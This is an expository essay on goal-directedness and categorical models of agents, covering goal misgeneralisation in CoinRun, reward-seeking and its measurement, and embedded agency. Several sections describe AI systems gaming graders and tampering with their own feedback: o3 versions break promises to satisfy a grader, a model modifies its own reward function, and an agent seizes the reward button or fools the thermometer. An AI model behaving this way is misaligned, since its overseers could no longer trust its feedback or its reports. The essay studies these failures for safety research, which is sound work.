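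For a small calculation in the same spirit, suppose an observer sees the person at the original heater's dial choose setting 2 at 12 degrees, 1 at 16 and 0 at 20. The possible devices are the 64 tables that assign one of four settings to each of these temperatures. The possible agents are four maximisers, with comfort targets of 12, 16, 20 and 24 degrees and the usual fuel charge. The choices fit only one table and one maximiser, the one with the target of 20. If the two families are equally likely at the start, as are the members within each, the odds are 1/4 to 1/64, or 16 to 1, in favour of an agent.

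This method reads a goal off behaviour, including the target, but the result depends on what the observer lists. An observer who had included a thousand possible targets would have favoured the device. Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. The method has little evidence to use when a system has few possible behaviours. If the observer had seen only the choice at 12 degrees, a quarter of each family would fit and the odds would be even. The method also considers only what a system does, so it may count a rock that is just the right size to block a pipe as an agent that wants to stop the water.

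*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. Given a policy, a causal model and a candidate utility function, the score measures how much better one can predict the policy by assuming that it pursues that utility than by assuming that it chooses at random. The predictor is the maximum entropy policy, the most random one that achieves a given expected utility. For a single choice, it picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The analyst sets β to the value that best predicts the policy.

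With the heater at 12 degrees, the four settings bring payoffs of −8, −5, −2 and −7. Someone who always picks setting 2 scores ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four options. Someone who always picks setting 1 behaves just as regularly but scores about 0.02, because a preference for high payoffs makes that choice at best slightly more likely than picking at random does. A person who picks at random scores 0. In the paper's experiment, which used a gridworld with a cliff, the score fell as the researchers made the policy more random.

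The score is always relative to a utility function. An analyst without a candidate can search for the one that gives the highest score, but then the habit of picking setting 1 also scores 1.39, under a utility that favours setting 1. If β may be negative, the saboteur who picks setting 0 also scores 1.39 on the heater's own payoffs.

### Swapping the effects

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would change its policy after learning that its actions had different effects. Their method takes a set of experiments on chosen variables and produces a diagram that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities.

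In another version of the experiment with the mouse on the ice, the cheese stays on the right 90% of the time, but the experimenters treat the ice so that the mouse ends up where it chose only 25% of the time, instead of 75%. The next table compares a mouse that has had enough trials to learn about any change with one that goes right out of habit.

| Conditions | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left | Learning mouse | Mouse with a habit |
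|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right | Right |
| Ice reversed | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left | Right |
| Ice and cheese both reversed | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right | Right |

The two mice are indistinguishable in the original conditions. After the ice changes, the learning mouse switches sides and keeps its success rate of 0.7, while the other mouse's rate drops to 0.3, so only the learning mouse counts as an agent.

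Another experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenters deliver cheese at random, regardless of the mouse's position, and let the mouse learn this. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice. So its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese, and the algorithm labels the cheese as the utility.

In categorical game terms, reversing the ice changes the arena but not the payoff function. The learning mouse behaves like a selection relation that responds to the resulting function from choices to payoffs, while the mouse with a habit behaves like one that ignores it. The test therefore gives a modeller experimental grounds for choosing which player to draw at the parameter port, a choice the footnote would suggest is entirely up to the modeller.

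The algorithm's output still depends on the modeller. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the model includes. If the experimenters forget to record the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as its utility, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. An actor–critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. With all the variables included, the algorithm finds two agents: an actor whose goal is to follow the critic's advice and a critic whose goal is to predict accurately. With fewer variables, it finds one agent whose goal is reward. In another example, a human and a robot share a utility and the algorithm merges them into a single agent.

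The proof that the algorithm finds the right diagram also assumes that any agent chooses optimally after every intervention. The algorithm could fail to identify a mouse as an agent if the mouse learns slowly, or only about some kinds of change.

### Trivial attributions

These accounts differ most over systems that nobody would call agents. The good regulator paper gives the example of a doorstop, which has one internal state and "succeeds" just by existing. The next table applies each account to an object of that kind.

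| Account | What the observer must supply | Result for a rock or doorstop | Category theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo and colleagues, 2021 | A model of a hidden world | Passes, with beliefs that never change | Yes, throughout |
| Biehl and Virgo | The same, plus a reward | Passes, since its only action is optimal | In its consistency equation |
| McGregor and colleagues | An imagined world with a success signal | Passes | Relies on coinduction, a related tool |
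| Virgo and colleagues, 2025 | A good set and a regulating set | Passes, with beliefs that never change | A diagram, but the proof uses only sets |
| Orseau and colleagues | Lists of agents and devices, with weights | Depends on the lists | No |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A causal model and usually a utility function | Scores zero, having only one option | No |
| Kenton and colleagues | Variables and ways to change them | Fails | No |

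The category theorists and their collaborators accept trivial cases. Virgo and colleagues defend this by arguing that creatures and robots that seem to regulate without any model do have models, but fairly trivial ones. A detective who eliminates suspects would be at the other extreme, because the beliefs attributed to the detective would change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues want a way to remove the trivial part of an interpretation but don't attempt one. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't determine which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer depends on limits on memory and other resources. That seems plausible, since an agent that stored a target of 20 degrees would need less memory than one that stored a separate setting for every temperature.

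Kenton's test excludes the rock but also some things that look like agents. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen would generally keep acting the same way if its actions had different effects, so by this definition the training process is an agent and the policy isn't. That may be right about where the goal came from, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to know what the finished policy will do.

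In 2026 *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposed using interventions to distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms inside the system that store and stabilise information about it. A heater with a target on a dial would be an easy case, because turning the dial from 20 to 24 changes the temperature at which the room settles, whereas a doorstop has no such setting. The paper applies its framework to systems from simple dynamical ones to language models, but leaves measuring and locating goals in increasingly capable AI systems to the research programme with which it ends. Such a criterion would rule out the imagined worlds of McGregor and colleagues, since the system stores no information about them. Determining whether the number on the dial is a temperature to approach or one to avoid would also require tracing how the rest of the heater uses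 it.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025) raise a different objection in *Agency at the Interface*, that interpretation maps assume a successful regulator and don't explain how it arose. They want to base agency on how a system generates its own large-scale variables, which then constrain its parts. They reserve agency in the full sense for organisms, arguing that designers assign the objectives of artificial systems. But that is a fact about a system's history, and two identical thermostats, one designed and one somehow grown, would give the same results in any experiment.

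### Goals that come from outside

All these tests look for the goal in the system or in the observer's description of it. In *An Externalist Teleology* (2021), Gunnar Babcock and Daniel McShea argue that it need not be in either, because larger external structures, which they call fields, direct goal-directed entities. For a bacterium swimming towards food, the field is a chemical gradient. If something knocks the bacterium off course, the gradient at its new position can still direct it. This accounts for the two marks of goal-directedness they emphasise, persistence (returning to a path after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points).

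On this view, attaching the objective from outside is not a defect of categorical cybernetics. A costate even resembles a field, because it defines feedback for every outcome the system could reach. For example, the comfort scores of −4 at 16 degrees and −8 at 12 degrees are defined before the room reaches either temperature.

The resemblance has limits. A chemist can measure a gradient without knowing what the bacterium will do, whereas the modeller writes down the comfort score. The gradient also doesn't determine which way the bacterium moves. Horibe and Suzuki describe bacteria that normally approach amino acids and sugars but turn away when the concentration is high enough to threaten their internal balance. Whether a bacterium approaches or retreats depends on its chemistry, much as the difference between a maximiser and a saboteur depends on who is at the dial. Babcock and McShea can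 reply that the internal machinery only responds to the field and doesn't contain the goal, but the field alone still isn't enough to predict where the bacterium will go. Their view supports putting part of the explanation at the edge of the diagram, but not treating whatever function the modeller puts there as a discovery.

### Could an interpretation supply the costate?

The machines in these papers fit the categorical framework. An agent in the good regulator paper has a function from internal states X to actions A, and another from X and a sensor reading in S to a new internal state. Together these functions form a lens from (X,X) to (A,S), so a costate on its right edge is a function from actions to readings. For a thermostat, this function would give the thermometer reading when the heater is on and when it is off. The costate on the edge that the machine actually has therefore describes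 its surroundings and isn't an objective.

An interpretation can supply an objective at another boundary. Biehl and Virgo combine the interpretation map ψ, which turns internal states into beliefs, with the best achievable value V* of each belief:

m ↦ V*(ψ(m))

This function assigns a real number to each internal state, so it has the type of a costate, like the value function of a decision process. For example, suppose the counter also announces which of its two coins it has, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Only the current announcement is included in the value. If the coins have biases of 75% and 25%, internal states 0, 1 and 2 have values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. If the biases are 90% and 10%, the values are 0.5, 0.9 and about 0.99. The same machine, making the same announcements, can therefore have different costates.

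A costate of this kind would also do a different job from the ones in earlier sections. In the toy learner, the costate of −0.1 travels back through the network and changes the weight, and learning stops without it. The reward in an interpretation never reaches the machine, and the success signal of McGregor and colleagues goes out on a channel the system can't observe. If the observer deleted either, the machine would carry on as before. Such a costate would fill its place in the diagram, but it would only describe the behaviour, not help cause it. Showing that the attributed value is a cause would require evidence that some physical signal in the machine carries it, which calls for the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues propose.

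No published construction seems to join the two approaches. In 2021 Virgo and colleagues noted that their interpretations lack the two-way structure of lenses, and they left the relationship to future work. They conjectured that smoothing, in which later evidence revises beliefs about earlier hidden states, would need something more like a lens. The 2025 theorem doesn't address the question, even though Capucci worked on it. The paper does suggest that category theory would suit a study of every possible division of a system into agent and environment, together with every goal that one could attribute to the agent. Such a study wouldn't depend on a particular observer's choice, but it would return all the admissible goals rather than a single one.

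## Does a fixed external objective suit agents that learn aims or can affect their own feedback?

An observer who tries to infer a machine's goal from its behaviour will find many admissible answers. In training, somebody has written the objective down, but it belongs to the training system, and users keep only part of that system. When the toy network's training ends, its user discards the loss, the learning rate, the optimiser and the label 6, and keeps the function f(p, −) with the weight fixed at 3, which triples its input.

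Three rules fit the training pair (2, 6) equally well: triple the input, add 4 to it, or always output 6. For an input of 5, they give 15, 9 and 6. The toy network gives 15 because it can only multiply. A network that could only add would have learned to add 4 from the same pair, with the same loss and costate.

We therefore need to separate the training objective, which determines how the weights change, from the learned goal, which is what the trained system tends towards in new situations, if anything. The CyberCat Institute similarly distinguishes loss, which learning optimises, from preference, which actions optimise. In its post on invariant preferences, the institute says the relationship between the two still needs deep study.

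### The coin and the end of the level

The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

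Langosco and colleagues call the reward for the coin the intended objective, and the reward the agent appears to pursue the behavioural objective. They define goal misgeneralisation using the previous section's comparison of agents with devices. The policy must earn little reward in the new environment, and modelling it as an agent with some goal must explain its movements better than modelling it as a device. In a small gridworld, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting point moved.

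Success rates can hide this failure because the coin is often in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that ignored the coin and moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%.

The remedy was to change the training levels, not the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough. In categorical terms, these changes affect the initial situations at the left edge and leave the payoff alone. They are also small when measured in reward. With 2% random levels, a policy that ignores the coin but still gets every coin at the end of a level and 55.5% of the others would average 9.91 points,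 against 10 for a policy that always fetches the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) takes the idea further and also reduced misgeneralisation, using an adversary that keeps choosing levels on which the agent falls far short of the best possible return.

The agents were actor–critic systems. The critic's value function, which estimates future reward, has the type of a costate and sits inside the agent, but it too would have given the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right and walked through it all 114 times. The actor's behaviour therefore matched neither the critic's estimates nor the reward function, which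 rewarded reaching the coin.

### Preferences with a history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a larger experiment on how such goals depend on the order of training. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve agents learned one target object each, and the other 96 learned a first target and then a second. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

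The researchers summarised each agent's choices by giving every object a score, so that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on score(A) − score(B). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The reward did not require choices between unfamiliar objects to be this coherent. The scores also have the type of a costate, but the researchers measured them after training instead of choosing them beforehand. They are still a summary of behaviour, based on the assumption that agents are attracted to objects with higher scores.

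The measured preferences didn't match the last reward. Features of the first target kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing their order could change the final preferences considerably. Two agents can therefore finish training with the same reward function yet pursue different objects.

These agents usually favoured shape over colour. In one of the 2021 maze experiments, however, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In both cases, the reward did not determine which feature the agent should follow. Brown and Young can partly predict which feature an agent will prefer by simulating how a few hidden variables change over its training history. If their method works beyond mazes, it could provide a map from the whole training history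 to the resulting preferences, which the training diagram lacks.

### Does a trained policy seek reward?

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that we shouldn't expect a trained agent to value its reward signal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish may become better at recognising and collecting it without caring about the reward.

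In the toy learner, for example, feedback changed the weight, but the prediction function never received the loss as an input. Planning agents are different, because dynamic programming uses the reward function to compare actions. In a note added in 2023, Turner, who signs the essays as TurnTrout, limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy using the rewards it receives, without learning a model of the environment.

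In a later post, Turner argues that language models that hardcode the answers to a test aren't counterexamples, because they are gaming the task's specification rather than seeking the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also withdraws one of his original arguments, that agents can't learn to seek reward because they know nothing about it early in training. Language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

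Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. According to one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set swapped these two preferences. Each copy was then given a coding task where it had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work.

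| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition, so the documents' main effect was the drop to 9%. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also adhered more closely to the coding style the grader supposedly preferred. Their response to disagreements between other authorities changed much less.

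This is good evidence that a trained policy can come to depend on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't refute Turner, who counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. In the promise test, the copies that broke their promises did so to complete the task. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another aim. The important comparison for the categorical account is between the two versions of o3, which came from the same training run but differ in how far the grader's preferences guide them. A diagram of that run would look the same for both versions.

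### Agents inside their world

Learned aims raise a problem about what is inside the agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) question whether we can draw a line around the agent. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and touching only the controller. Emmy is part of the world she acts on. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

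A costate suits Alexei because his game has a fixed set of outcomes and, once it is closed, a function from choices to results. To write this function, the modeller must decide which events count as choices and what would have followed from choices that nobody made. Emmy has no such function to consult, because her own choice is a fact about the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill to show what can go wrong. As an arena, this is trivial. The payoff function returns 5 for the first bill and 10 for the second, so a maximiser takes the ten. Suppose instead that the agent is a program that knows its own source code and must work out the payoffs by proving theorems. It takes the five if it finds a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. Otherwise it takes the ten.

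The agent would take the five if it could prove the statement “if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0”. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in ordinary logic an “if” statement with a false condition is true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove that implication. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, the statement is then provable. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the five.

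The payoffs were correct, and the agent was built to choose the larger one. It failed because it had to work out the function from choices to payoffs from the inside, whereas every player in a categorical game is given that function.

Agents that have to reason about each other raise another difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, considers every computable environment but isn't computable itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second AIXI may therefore fall outside the class the first one considers, so the usual guarantees don't apply. A categorical modeller can treat one player as part of the other's context without this problem, but only because the modeller isn't one of the players.

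### When actions reach the feedback

An agent inside its world may also be able to interfere with its own feedback. Demski and Garrabrant imagine programmers who press a reward button when AIXI does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. Researchers call this kind of interference wireheading.

We can test whether a lens can represent such a case by giving the person at the original heater's dial one more option. When the room is at 12 degrees, the person can leave the heater off and put a lamp beside the thermometer, which then reads 20. This costs as much as one step of the setting. An outcome is now a pair, the room's temperature and the thermometer's reading.

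| Option | Room | Reading | Payoff if the reading counts | Payoff if the room counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting 0 | 12 | 12 | −8 | −8 |
| Setting 1 | 16 | 16 | −5 | −5 |
| Setting 2 | 20 | 20 | −2 | −2 |
| Setting 3 | 24 | 24 | −7 | −7 |
| Lamp | 12 | 20 | −1 | −9 |

A maximiser uses the lamp if the payoff depends on the reading, and chooses setting 2 if it depends on the room. So a lens can represent tampering once the modeller enlarges the outcome type. The last two columns come from two costates on the same arena. Without the lamp, the two columns always agree, so no choice among the four settings could reveal which costate the person has.

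The same method works if the agent can change the scoring rule. Let an outcome be a pair (y, k′), where y is the final temperature and k′ is the rule in force at the end. If k is the original rule, two possible costates are

- current rule: (y, k′) ↦ k′(y)
- original rule: (y, k′) ↦ k(y)

Suppose the agent can move the target from 20 to 12 degrees for a penalty of one unit. This plan scores −1 under the changed target and −9 under the original one. An agent whose costate uses the changed target will move the target and leave the room cold, while one whose costate uses the original target will heat the room. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar distinction, which they credit to Daniel Dewey. An agent that evaluates plans with its present scoring rule has no reason to replace that rule, because the plan to replace it scores poorly under that rule.

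The framework allows both costates and doesn't favour either. The first contains very little, because it applies whatever rule it is given and the 20 degrees are now part of the outcome. If the agent acts repeatedly, an iteration context can keep the altered rule in the environment's memory. This partly addresses Sutton and Barto's convention that reward lies beyond the agent's control. The agent can change the reward it receives, but the function that describes how its actions change that reward stays fixed.

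The rule k′ scores temperatures, but the costate scores pairs. If the agent could also replace the rule that scores pairs, the modeller would have to enlarge the set of outcomes again. No enlargement can cover every rule, because by Cantor's theorem a set Y has too few elements to give every function from Y to R its own outcome, provided R has at least two elements. A modeller can avoid this problem by admitting only some rules, such as those that a short program can express, but has to choose them in advance. In practice, the modeller also has to anticipate possibilities such as the lamp.

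Scoring by the original rule doesn't help if that rule refers to something else the agent can alter. If the rule is to satisfy the resident, the agent might persuade the resident to enjoy the cold. Demski and Garrabrant give the more extreme example of a drug that makes people care only about the drug. They also discuss decoupled feedback, in which information about one state comes from another state, so that corruption in a state doesn't distort the feedback about it. A thermometer in the next room would provide such feedback for the heater, as long as the lamp stays where it is.

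### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, introduced in 2020, also use category theory and deal with the boundary more directly. A frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possibilities for the environment, and a function A × E → W. It contains no reward, payoff or feedback.

For the heater, let W be the final temperatures, A the four settings, and E the starting temperatures 12 and 16. Setting 2 leads to 20 or 24 degrees, so the agent can ensure that the room reaches at least 20, but no setting ensures exactly 20. If the agent can read the thermometer first, its options become plans, and the plan “setting 2 at 12 degrees, setting 1 at 16” ensures exactly 20. These two frames have the same worlds but differ in what we count as the agent's options.

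A map from one frame to another sends the first agent's options forward and the second environment's possibilities backward, so that evaluating in either frame gives the same world. This resembles a lens, except that the backward function doesn't take the agent's option as an input. Exchanging A and E always gives another frame, so agent and environment have symmetric roles, and no objective distinguishes them.

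A frame is therefore much like an arena without a payoff. Adding a single score k: W → R gives every frame over W a payoff table. This has some appeal when the agent's boundary is in dispute, because the objective is defined on the world rather than on one particular boundary. But each frame still assumes a function that gives the result of every option, so the score does not help the agent with the two bills.

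Hirsh's *Finding the Right Abstractions Summit Summary* describes a May 2021 meeting between AI safety researchers and category theorists, where Stuart Armstrong spoke on Cartesian frames and Smithe on statistical games. Hirsh noticed that when a safety researcher posed a problem about truth or goodness, a category theorist would often start by taking the concept apart.

### Replies from the categorical side

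Smithe opens *Structured Active Inference* by asking how to model an agent as it gets on a bicycle. The paper's appendix sketches “meta-agents”, whose possible configurations are whole models, each with its own interface. An action changes the agent's structure by replacing one model with another suitably related to it. This would let an agent gain or lose inputs and outputs while it runs, which an ordinary lens doesn't allow.

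The sketch shows that this mathematics can naturally describe a changing boundary, but not that the agent could choose its own aims. Smithe suggests only that "one might imagine" such an agent minimising free energy to find the structure that best explains its observations. The criterion stays the same after each change, and the modeller has to specify the possible structures at the start.

A second reply concerns an agent whose internal state its neighbours can change. Master (2023), in *How to stay locally safe in a global world*, considers a machine that must stay within a set of safe states. For a machine on its own, one can check that every state it could reach is safe, but other machines may be able to change its state directly.

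The thermostat from the previous section, whose room alternates between 19 and 20 degrees, is safe on its own if the safe range is 19 to 25. It is no longer safe if a room at 20 degrees can trigger a neighbour's vent and the open vent can cool the room to 17, even though the thermostat's own rules haven't changed. In the full version, which the CyberCat Institute republished in 2024, Jade Master proposes to find such failures by following every path through the network that returns to the original machine.

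This loosens the sharp boundary between agent and environment that Demski and Garrabrant object to, because influence no longer has to pass through one input and one output. But the safe range and the network of possible influences are still fixed in advance. Master describes the proof of the main theorem as "half-completed". The theorem also needs a small correction. As written, the definition of safety would count any reachable state of a neighbour as a violation, so it should cover only the machine's own states.

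Perhaps the best defence of a fixed external objective is that the framework is for specifying systems, not for identifying agents that already exist. An engineer who designs a heater knows where its controls are and what it is for. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, likewise separate the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to achieve them, although they allow the two to overlap. On this view, an external objective is the user's goal, so it would be odd to look for it inside the tool.

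Much of the recent interest in category theory for AI safety has this practical aim. *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025) suggests that software based on abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify formally. In a March 2026 discussion, the mathematician John Baez described the British project Safeguarded AI as a way to tell an AI exactly what to do and check that it does exactly that, but added that this isn't quite the same as alignment.

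The defence justifies putting the objective outside a system when people build the system and know its boundary, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce a system that pursues the objective. In CoinRun, the reward correctly specified the coin, and the agents still ran past it. The CyberCat Institute has proposed to solve this problem with network architectures that provably act on the designer's preferences whatever they learn. When it published the idea in 2024, it had no funding for the work, and it acknowledged that such a system would be only as safe as its model of the world is accurate. For example, a heater that provably acts to keep a room at 20 degrees would still leave it at 12 if it relied on a thermometer warmed by a nearby lamp.
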